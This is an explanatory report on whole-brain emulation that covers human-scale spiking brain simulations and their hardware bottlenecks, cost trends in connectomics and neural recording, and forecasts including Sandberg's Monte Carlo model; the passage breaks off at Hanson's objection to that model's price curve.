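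The team used a structural MRI scan to measure the grey matter in each of about 24,000 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, and distributed the neurons according to these volumes. An average voxel of cortex received about 830,000 neurons and an average voxel of cerebellum about 43 million. Diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, supplied the probability of a connection between any two voxels. Only 0.72% of the possible links had a probability above zero. Within each voxel of cortex, the team connected the layers according to a scheme that other researchers had measured in cats. They then chose the connections between individual neurons by random draw.

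MRI scans can't show synapses, and diffusion scans don't show which way a fibre carries signals. The result is therefore a map of one person's large fibre bundles, with invented connections at both ends.

The network has 47.8 trillion synapses, or 556 per neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, rounds this to 600 and considers it five to ten times too low. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells with four types of synaptic receptor. Lu and colleagues say they left out a lot, including the time signals take to travel, many receptors and ion channels, and the synaptic changes that underlie learning.

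On 14,012 graphics processors, simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time applies to the highest firing rate. Schons reports that the run covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take almost ten hours at that speed.

The team compared the simulation with functional MRI recordings, which track blood oxygen. At rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the fitting method continually adjusts synapse strengths throughout the recording to make the simulation follow it. The team also fitted a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, then drew the full model's parameters from the resulting distributions. Lu and colleagues report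 that networks of different sizes produce highly consistent signals. If so, comparison with the scans cannot distinguish the full model from one with 1/430 as many neurons, and it provides no evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons matter.

A visual task was a harder test of the model. One of the authors looked at 30 pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. From the scans, the team estimated the input to the primary visual area, injected it into the model and let the activity spread, leaving the other regions set as they had been for the resting state. The simulated signals had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real ones, ranging from 0.35 in the brainstem to 0.79 in the cerebellum. The team then trained a statistical model on the real brain activity and used it to predict the ratings from the simulated activity. The predictions correlated at 0.575 with the actual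 ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

This is a real prediction for the regions outside the visual area, although the input came from the same scans and the sample is 30 ratings by one person. Lu and colleagues say that matching blood-oxygen signals voxel by voxel is of limited use for validating the model.

### Newer runs

Every large run has had to give up something, whether neurons, synapses or the detail of its cells.

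| Machine | Part of the brain | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Model neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, Japan (2021) | Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 79 | Point |
| Fudan's cluster, China (2024) | Whole human brain | 86 billion | 556 | Point |
| Fugaku, Japan (2025) | Mouse cortex | 9 million | 2,900 | Biophysically detailed |
| LineShine, China (2026) | Whole human brain | 86 billion | 1,200 | Point |
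| JUPITER, Germany (planned) | Human cortex | 20 billion | 5,000 | Point |

The cerebellum simulation on the K computer ran 578 times slower than real time. Its builders took cell densities and connection probabilities from anatomical studies and, unlike most teams, tested a behaviour, the reflex by which the eyes follow a moving scene. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model's Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes a second. Those rates fall within the range found in animal studies, but that range is wide, from 20 to 100.

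Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report using 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, each a small computer itself, to simulate 9 million biophysically detailed neurons with 26 billion synapses. The team took cell models and region-to-region connections from the Allen Institute's databases. The individual synapses cannot be copies of a real animal's, because the largest piece of mouse cortex that anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The results that Feng and colleagues cite from the run are about computing performance, namely an estimated $7.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second and good scaling to more than 150,000 nodes.

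Feng and colleagues' own run, from September 2026, has the most synapses of any whole-human-brain simulation so far with wiring based on scans. It simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team used a method similar to Fudan's, basing the neurons on MRI volumes and the links between voxels on diffusion scans, and drawing the synapses at random, with strengths that never change. The model divides the cortex into 18,432 voxels, the same as the number of nodes in the run, so the team may have chosen how finely to divide the brain partly to suit the machine.

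Feng and colleagues measure in detail how efficiently the program uses LineShine but give no speed relative to real time. Their biological evidence is plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons in the touch area, under a "normal" and an "epilepsy" setting. They describe the activity under the epilepsy setting as more irregular and less stable. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI, which they regard as a promising direction for research.

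JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre, has 5,884 nodes with 23,536 combined processor chips, according to *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025). Futurism reports that a team led by the Jülich physicist Markus Diesmann has shown that a spiking network can scale on JUPITER to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. The team plans to join existing models of smaller brain regions into one simulation. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* highlights a different kind of brain research, an AI model that maps brain structure from images of 21 post-mortem brains.

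None of these simulations used a connectome of the brain whose size it matched, so none meets the 2025 survey's conditions for even a minimal emulation, and using more nodes would not have changed that.

### How much computing a brain needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron in real time takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Their calculations cover point neurons and neurons with five compartments. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the requirements for a whole brain, assuming that a human neuron needs as much computation and memory as a mouse neuron.

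| | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | $2 \times 10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{14}$ | $3 \times 10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |

A single top-end graphics processor can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to eight processors to have enough memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer with a measured speed of $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second and 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, exceeds both the speed and memory figures for a human brain.

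Schons, who led the 2025 survey, later published similar estimates for memory but much higher ones for arithmetic, at $5$ to $10 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second for the mouse and about $10^{19}$ for a human. He estimates that meeting these requirements would take about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. His arithmetic figure for the mouse is 50 to 100 times the survey's rounded estimate of $10^{14}$, which suggests how imprecise such calculations are, even when the same person works on both.

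The computation required rises steeply with the detail of the neuron model. A Hodgkin–Huxley cell that takes 1,000 operations per millisecond needs 25 to 250 times as many as a leaky integrate-and-fire cell, and each added compartment increases the number further. At the same number of operations per neuron as the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku, a human brain would need about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second to run as fast as that simulation did, or 40 times El Capitan's measured speed. The true figure might be lower, since most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few branches.

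Neither of the survey's two cases includes neuromodulation or long-term changes in synapses, so the resulting emulation could not form new memories. The estimates also cover only running a finished model. Fitting its parameters to data beforehand may take a great deal of computing too, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

### Why the processors wait

El Capitan's theoretical computing speed should be enough to run a human brain of point neurons in real time, but processors in such simulations spend most of their time waiting for data. LineShine sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second during the human-scale run, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak. Schons attributes the slowness of the Fudan run mainly to communication between processors.

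The cause is the work the program does when a neuron fires. It looks up the neuron's synapses and adds a small number to the input of each receiving cell. Each addition is trivial, but the processor has to fetch the receiving cells' data from scattered places in memory. Many of these cells are on other chips, so the program also has to send messages. On LineShine the average message was 357 bytes long, while network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. In the Fudan program, all the processors also had to finish one step before any could start the next, so the faster ones had to wait for the slowest.

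By a rough calculation, the fast memory in LineShine is more than 100 times too slow for a simple simulator to run a human brain model in real time. Simple simulators update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. If the model's state fills 2,000 terabytes, real-time simulation requires reading 20 million terabytes a second. The fast memory in LineShine's 18,432 nodes can deliver about 150,000 terabytes a second.

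Programmers can avoid most of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Updating 100 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second takes $10^{18}$ updates a second. If the neurons fire four times a second, at the high end of typical resting rates in human recordings, only $4 \times 10^{14}$ are necessary, or 2,500 times fewer. The reduction shrinks as neurons fire more often, and is hard to achieve for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously. Feng and colleagues also make use of the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. Their program sends the message early, while the processors are still calculating, and delivers it when the spike is due to arrive.

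Better hardware will help less than the headline speeds suggest. Peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips only 1.4-fold in the same interval. Over 20 years, those rates compound to 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links. If an emulation needs 1,000 compartments per neuron instead of five, and the data it moves grow in proportion, arithmetic speed would take about 10 years to make up the 200-fold difference, while memory bandwidth would take 23. A forecast that extrapolates only arithmetic speed will therefore give too early a date even for the hardware.

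### Size without behaviour

In 2014 Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo, then at the University of Waterloo in Canada, argued that large brain models would probably deliver their promised benefits only if their builders tied them closely to behaviour and used methods that allow the level of detail to vary. They were worried about projects that insist on one "correct" level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it. In a talk the same year, *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, Eliasmith (2014) said that the Human Brain Project's and IBM's models showed no interesting movement, perception or thought, and were therefore hard to compare with much of what scientists know about the brain.

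Eliasmith's alternative was Spaun, a model with 2.5 million point neurons, about 1/34,000 of the number of neurons in a human brain. It performs eight tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and recalling lists, and writes its answers with a simulated arm.

Behaviour is in one respect a better measure than size, because a model can fail a behavioural test. A network of 86 billion randomly connected neurons matches the human brain's neuron count however it behaves. The demand for adjustable detail is also useful. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, holds that an explanatory model should contain only the detail that makes a causal difference. A modeller can look for that detail by replacing simple neurons with complex ones and checking whether performance changes, but only if the model performs a task.

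Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of progress towards emulation, because a system can perform a task without working the way a brain does. A chatbot, for example, would outperform every model in this section. Spaun's builders decided what each part should compute and then solved for connections that would compute it. Its success shows that spiking neurons can do the eight tasks, but not that a brain does them the same way.

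Defenders of large runs can reply that Eliasmith and Trujillo judge the runs by the wrong standard. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), all participants in the Human Brain Project, describe the project's goal as building general-purpose simulators that can run many candidate models, including ones nobody has proposed yet. On this view, a human-scale run tests how the software and the machine handle the load, and the wiring is only there to make that load realistic. The philosopher Matteo Colombo, in *Why build a virtual brain?*, discusses a similar idea, that scientists learn about the computer's performance from such projects rather than about the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also class the human-scale runs as feasibility studies.

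This is a good defence of the runs, which have shown real progress as load tests. Izhikevich's model ran 4.3 million times slower than real time. Fudan's ran at most 119 times slower, though it had about a twentieth of the synapses and used several hundred times as many processors. But anyone who accepts this defence can't use the size of a simulation to predict when whole-brain emulation will arrive, because a load test doesn't show when there will be a realistic brain model to run.

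These simulations also demand less of a computer than an emulation would. Feng and colleagues, like Izhikevich, saved memory by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, their compression methods together cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. Regeneration works because the connections are random and never change, so the computer can reproduce them from a short string of numbers. To emulate a scanned brain, a computer would have to store each connection individually and, if the emulation is to learn, keep updating the connections' strengths. The Fudan team did store its synapses, but its model had only 556 per neuron, and they did not change through learning.

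## Trends in the cost of mapping brains and recording their activity

The human-scale simulations drew their connections at random because nobody has a map of the real ones. Researchers have completed connectomes only for worms, fruit flies and a few other tiny animals. The cost per neuron of those maps has fallen more than a hundredfold since the 1980s, and forecasters extend the trend to mice and people. An emulation also needs recordings of living neurons to set the model's parameters and test it. Recording has improved quickly too, but in large brains it faces physical limits that mapping does not.

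### From tissue to wiring diagram

To make a connectome, technicians fix, stain and slice a brain, electron microscopes image the sections, software traces the neurons, and people proofread the result. In some laboratories, the microscope instead images the top of an uncut block, a machine removes that layer, and the cycle repeats. Proofreaders look for splits, where the software broke one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it joined two neurons into one.

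Proofreading has dominated the cost because small errors have large effects. An axon running straight through 30-nanometre-thick sections crosses about 33,000 of them per millimetre. If the software loses track of the axon in one section, the map also loses every synapse further along.

Proofreading the adult fly brain map published in 2024 took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. That is about 28 minutes for each of its 140,000 neurons, in line with the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for a fly neuron. He estimates 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has more branches. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully tracing just 1,500 neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that researchers have mapped took over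 a million manual corrections, or more than 650 per neuron.

### The Wellcome estimate for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a report on what a complete mouse connectome would require. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, adapted the same estimate and included $400 million a year for two years of aligning and tracing. On those figures, proofreading accounts for 86–95% of the total cost.

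Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that a whole mouse connectome would take about 100,000 person-years of manual work and recommends it as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Spread across 70 million neurons, that is a little under three hours per neuron, far less than Schons's 40 hours. Schons also prices proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would make $70 billion for a mouse. Baseline estimates therefore differ by a factor of three to ten, as do any savings calculated from them.

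### Three ways to reduce the proofreading

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, uses software to reduce errors in tracing neurons. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had checked, so it could learn how real neurons branch and curve. When the program considers joining two fragments, the network scores whether the result looks like a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods of this kind cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. Schons puts the reduction in human proofreading at about 80-fold.

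*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes later work at Google, in which researchers trained a second model on 1,795 human-verified mouse axons until it could generate artificial ones that experts could not tell from real ones. Adding these to PATHFINDER's training data reduced errors by 4.4%, which Januszewski and Rieger equate to saving 157 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years. Schons's figure for PATHFINDER's speed, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, gives nearly the same answer. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years is 28 times as high, so the 80-fold figure must start from a higher estimate than Wellcome's.

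Both calculations extrapolate from small samples. According to Payne and colleagues, nobody has yet traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring one millimetre on each side, because lost or damaged sections break the block into pieces. Mapping a mouse brain would require tracing about 500 such blocks.

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers inject a mouse brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. Every neuron picks up a random few of the viruses and fills with the matching proteins, which serve as its barcode. Eighteen markers allow 262,143 combinations. The researchers then use antibodies to make the markers glow, over seven rounds of staining, imaging and washing.

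In a pilot on a piece of mouse hippocampus, 80% of the cells had a barcode that no other cell shared. Software using the barcodes traced labelled neurons eight times further before making a mistake than software using a single colour. It could also reconnect neurons across gaps, which could help where sections are damaged. However, the pilot covered only 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is more than 40,000 times larger. Payne and colleagues estimate that the injected brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes. In a fully labelled brain, each barcode would therefore appear in about 700 neurons, and the software would still need position and shape to tell those neurons apart.

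PRISM depends on expansion microscopy, which researchers introduced in 2015. They embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and the gel swells and stretches the tissue evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but after 20-fold expansion it can separate details that were originally 10 nanometres apart. Light microscopes are much simpler than electron microscopes. They also show colour, so one specimen can reveal both the wiring and the molecules at a synapse. Electron microscopes mostly miss those molecules.

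In 2025 Google and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria used a light-microscopy technique to map all the neurons and connections in a block of brain tissue. In *A new light on neural connections*, Januszewski and Jain (2025) report that it worked as well as electron microscopy. Other light microscopes have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that they did so at lower resolution. A cheap mouse connectome would require one system with both that speed and the finer resolution.

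### A mouse connectome for $100 million

Schons argues that these three advances could make a full mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. Wellcome's imaging budget alone was two to three times that sum, so the estimate depends on expansion microscopy replacing electron microscopes. It also depends on much less proofreading than PATHFINDER requires today. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so 3,600 person-years of proofreading would cost $250–750 million. Even if everything else were free, the amount of proofreading would have to fall by another factor of 2.5 to 7.5 to fit the $100 million budget.

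Barcodes might supply that factor. Payne and colleagues suggest combining them with software that evaluates the shapes of neurons, as PATHFINDER does, but present this as future work. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" and only later ones would cost tens of millions, assuming software takes over nearly all proofreading. The higher figure fits the evidence better, though it is still at most a twentieth of Wellcome's estimate.

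The main public effort to map the mouse brain is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. It aims to develop the capacity to make whole-brain wiring diagrams, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales*. Schons writes that it should scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

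The programme is still testing its methods. A Harvard team is testing feasibility on 10 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, and NIH's *A Center for High-throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics* (2024) notes that the whole brain is 50 times larger. The Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in fine detail, plus half a brain at 120 nanometres, which is too coarse to follow the thinnest axons. The institute also has a $4.3 million award for expansion microscopy that runs until 2028, and HigherGov, a database of government contracts, listed that work as ongoing in June 2026.

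If the infrastructure is ready in 2033 and imaging takes the five years Wellcome assumed, the images would be complete in 2038. A privately funded project could be faster. But in April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger still described reconstructing entire mammalian brains as "far out of reach", and human verification as the slowest step.

### Extrapolating the cost per neuron

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the cost to fall to roughly $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human.

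If the cost keeps falling at a constant rate, the year in which it reaches a target is

$$t = 2025 + T \log_{10}\frac{C_0}{C}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost in 2025, $C$ is the target and $T$ is the number of years in which the cost falls tenfold.

From 1986 to 2025, the cost fell 165-fold, or tenfold every 17.6 years. The three-page summary by Zanichelli and colleagues projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030. To get there from $100 in 2025, it would have to fall tenfold every 2.5 years.

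| Starting cost and goal | Historical rate | Projected rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100, mouse for $1 billion | 2043 | 2028 |
| $1,000, mouse for $1 billion | 2060 | 2030 |
| $100, human for $1 billion | 2095 | 2035 |
| $1,000, human for $1 billion | 2113 | 2038 |

A starting cost of $1,000 per neuron is more realistic for both goals, since the $100 figure is for the small neurons of flies and fish. Starting from $1,000, the two rates give dates about 30 years apart for the mouse and about 75 years apart for the human. A larger budget brings the date forward most at the slow rate. With $100 billion for a human brain, the target rises to about $1 per neuron, which costs would reach in 2078 instead of 2113 at the historical rate.

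The historical rate comes from very few projects on different animals, but a comparison within one species roughly supports it. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that the first worm took a decade to map, while eight worms completed in 2021 took two years in total. That is a 40-fold gain in speed per worm over 35 years, or tenfold every 22 years.

There is now some reason to prefer the faster rate for the mouse. If proofreading took 3,600 person-years, it would cost $4 to $11 per neuron, which is close to the target, though the budget must also cover imaging. The faster rate is hard to believe for the human brain, because it relies on automating one expensive step, and the savings run out once that step costs almost nothing. A human neuron takes up about twice as much tissue as a mouse neuron, so a proofreader using PATHFINDER could cover about five an hour. With a budget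 of $0.01 per neuron, that hour could cost only five cents. If proofreading became that cheap, imaging would be the main expense. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain, and imaging it at Wellcome's prices would cost more than $500 billion.

### Recording neurons in living brains

Researchers record single neurons in a living brain in two main ways. Electrodes detect individual spikes but typically record no more than about 1,000 neurons at a time. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This captures many more cells, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of a fast-firing neuron.

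Multiplying the number of neurons by the number of samples per second gives a rough measure of progress.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Calcium imaging in mice today | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17 trillion |

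Schons, the source of these figures, describes the gain so far as a thousandfold, but the figures multiply out to 20,000-fold. A whole mouse brain requires another 700-fold increase. The summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives growth of fivefold per decade, and at that rate the increase would take until about 2066. Their full report finds faster growth, about a hundredfold since 2008, which would move the date to 2049.

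Neither date is a good forecast, because brain tissue scatters light. In a mouse, microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and much of the brain lies deeper. Electrodes can go deeper but damage the tissue they pass through, and if each recorded 1,000 neurons, a mouse brain would need 70,000 of them. Researchers are testing chemicals that make living tissue more transparent, but Zanichelli and colleagues still consider single-cell recording of the whole brain physically infeasible in mice. Schons writes in his guide that it may not happen until late this century, "if at all".

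The largest share of neurons recorded in any animal is about 80%, in larval zebrafish, which are small and transparent. Researchers have recorded about 50% of the worm's neurons while holding it still, but less than a third while it crawls, because its head swings too fast and its body bends too much for software to keep track of the cells. The million neurons recorded in mice are between 1% and 2% of the total. Most of these recordings last minutes or hours. They also leave out most of the brain's chemistry, since sensors exist for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds of substances that modulate neurons.

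Mapping has no comparable barrier. Microscopes can image a preserved brain for years, whereas a living brain has to survive the measurement and keep behaving normally. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect connectomes of ever larger brains but only sparse recordings of their activity.

### Why data is the bottleneck

Even a simple model neuron has hundreds of parameters that must be set, including those for its synapses. Hardware from the 1980s could already have simulated a worm's 302 neurons, but there is still no convincing digital worm. Schons attributes this mainly to a lack of data for setting the parameters.

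Public archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-cell recordings from all animals combined, according to an analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues quote. Divided among the neurons of one mouse, that would be less than three minutes each. Experts told Zanichelli's team that less than 5% of existing data is public.

Recording an undisturbed brain for longer would not be enough to determine a model's parameters. The neurons tend to be active in the same combinations, so many different sets of parameters fit the recording equally well. To find out whether one neuron drives another, experimenters have to stimulate the first and record the second. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, allows this for many cells, but it is harder than recording alone.

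The most useful datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal, but they are rare. The most complete so far comes from a larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of its neurons, then scanned its brain. The project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. When Schons described it in 2026, proofreading was still under way and the connectome was due that year.

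Models of mouse and human brains will need a way to infer function from structure, which researchers would have to learn from small animals. Researchers do not yet know whether a connectome contains enough information for this.

### Schons's forecast

Schons's 2026 forecast for emulation draws on dozens of conversations with experts and on his own guesses from these trends. He calls the budgets and dates for mice and humans optimistic.

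| Brain | Date | Cost | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | In three to eight years | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten years, 10 times the cost |
| Human | By the late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years, 10 times the cost |

With the overrun, the human date ranges from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. The mouse and human dates also hold only if a small brain is successfully emulated first, which requires enough investment and better recordings. Emulating the larger brains also requires a way to infer activity from structure, an approach Schons calls speculative. He doesn't put a probability on any of this. The models would be generic, combining data from many individuals, so the forecast doesn't cover copying a particular person.

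If the first small-brain emulation arrives in 2034, at the late end of his range, a mouse emulation would have to follow within five years to arrive in the 2030s. The mouse connectome itself may not exist until the end of that period, according to the public programme's schedule.

Schons allows tens of billions of dollars for the entire human emulation, but he extrapolates from the mouse that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He must therefore expect equipment to become several times cheaper.

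### Whether AI shortens the path

Jain, who works on connectomics at Google, and Lichtman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, argue that AI will drive much of the field's further progress. They expect it to trace neurons, recognise cell types in images and estimate the physiological values that a wiring diagram lacks. Schons agrees that AI will speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. He argues that chemistry and physics limit the speed of tissue work, and that much of the skill comes only from years of laboratory practice.

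Wellcome's plan for mapping the mouse brain shows how both can be right. If AI did everything after imaging instantly and for free, the cost would fall more than 70-fold, from as much as $22 billion to $300 million, but the time would fall only 3.4-fold, from 17 years to five. Buying more microscopes could shorten the five years. AI therefore reduces the cost of a mouse connectome far more than the time a funded project would need to finish one.

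Machine learning can also speed up imaging to some extent. SmartEM, a system from Harvard, MIT and other partners, uses it to run common single-beam electron microscopes about ten times faster, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). Its developers expect the system eventually to match the performance of rare and expensive machines. That would let many more laboratories contribute but would not speed up the fastest microscopes.

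The information in the data limits model fitting. Jain and Lichtman propose training AI on sparse recordings and dense wiring maps from the same tissue, so that it learns to estimate the strength of synapses. This needs more aligned datasets, which are slow to produce, and no algorithm can choose between two sets of parameters that predict the same recordings. An algorithm could, however, identify which neurons to stimulate to tell the two sets apart.

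This kind of planning is the best reason to think Schons underrates AI. If better planning had halved the hundreds of attempts behind the zebrafish dataset, it would have saved months of laboratory work without making any experiment faster. It would save the most time in small animals, where an experiment takes days or weeks and researchers can repeat it, and the least for a human brain, where one scan would take years.

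Cheaper mapping will not necessarily lead to maps of larger brains. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fly connectome, is now leading a $19 million effort to make the technology available for smaller, comparative projects rather than pursuing another "Mount Everest" connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

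Imaging a human brain would be an enormous job even with perfect tracing software. Wellcome's plan uses 100 microscope-years for a mouse brain, which scales to about 270,000 for a human brain. Finishing in ten years would take 27,000 electron microscopes of the kind Wellcome assumed. Fast light microscopes with enough resolution could greatly reduce that number, so a human map by the 2040s depends more on building them than on improving tracing further.

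## Probability models and surveys of experts

Schons gave dates and possible overruns for emulating a mouse and a human, but no probabilities. Other forecasters have produced probabilities in two ways. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, combined guesses about each step in a computer model. Several research teams have asked groups of experts for years or percentages. Both methods produce numbers, such as a 50% chance by 2064, that people tend to repeat without the conditions they depend on.

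### How Sandberg's model works

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn the roadmap's requirements into a probability for each year. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the outcome, and starts again with new values. After many draws, the share of outcomes before a given year serves as the probability of arrival by then. Sandberg ran 100,000 draws, each with the same steps:

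1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs, from a bell curve centred near the roadmap's level 5 (ion channels and branched cells) with a spread of about one level. The roadmap's estimates convert this level into a computing requirement $C$.
2. Draw a budget $B$ for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so $1–10 million is as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
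3. Resample historical data on computing prices and fit an S-shaped curve $M(t)$, the computing power a dollar buys in year $t$. The curve rises quickly and then levels off.
4. Draw the year in which serious research starts, with every year of the next 30 equally likely. Some research existed in 2014, so this means a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains.
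5. Draw the time scanning takes from that start, from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Negative values become positive.
6. Draw the time neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a running model, counted from the same start. This curve is much wider, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware date is the year in which the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time:

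$$B \cdot M(T_{\text{hardware}}) = C$$

An emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

$$T_{\text{arrival}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Here is one draw worked by hand, with invented numbers. The level comes out at 5, which requires $10^{22}$ operations per second. The budget is $100 million, so each dollar has to buy $10^{14}$ operations per second. On this draw's price curve, a dollar buys $10^9$ in 2020 and $10^{14}$ in 2050, and the curve levels off just below $10^{16}$. The hardware is therefore ready in 2050. Research starts in 2031. Scanning takes 14 years, until 2045, and neuroscience takes 26, until 2057. The emulation arrives in 2057 because neuroscience is the last of the three to be ready.

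Changing one value may leave the arrival date the same or mean that emulation never arrives. If level 4 were enough and required only $10^{18}$ operations per second, the hardware would be ready in the 2020s, but the emulation would still arrive in 2057. If the level stayed at 5 and the budget fell to $1 million, each dollar would have to buy $10^{16}$ operations per second. This curve never reaches that value, so the draw would end without an emulation.

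### The results, and the draws they leave out

Among the draws that produced an emulation, 2.4% did so before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The dates exclude the 20% of draws in which computing never became cheap enough. Counting them lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40% and delays the 50% date to the early 2070s. Sandberg also left out the possibility that brains are not computable, or that scans cannot capture the relevant data, because he saw no way to estimate it. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that neither obstacle exists would have to reduce the 40% to 24%.

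Sandberg also ran the model with older computing data from earlier versions of the paper, and with an exponential curve that never levels off.

| Computing prices | Quartiles, if emulation arrives | Draws that never get enough computing | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data published in 2006, S-curve | 2053, 2064, 2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35% |
| Data published in 2001, S-curve | 2047, 2059, 2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32% |
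| Exponential curve | 2101, 2115, 2129 | None | Usually hardware |

The older data give an earlier median even though they imply less computing power in the long run. This is partly because the median covers only draws in which emulation succeeds. The draws that need the most computing power would have supplied many of the late dates, but they fail and drop out when computing levels off early. Across all draws, the older data give about a 25% chance of an emulation by 2059, and the newer data give roughly 30%. With the older data, the chance never reaches 50%.

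Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair for his general conclusion that the probability can go from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but not for the median date, which moves from 2064 to 2115 when one curve changes shape.

### Hanson's objection to the price floor

The economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop in Oxford, welcomed an early version of the model but rejected its price curve. The model used an S-curve, in which the price of computing approached a floor by about 2040 and stayed there forever.

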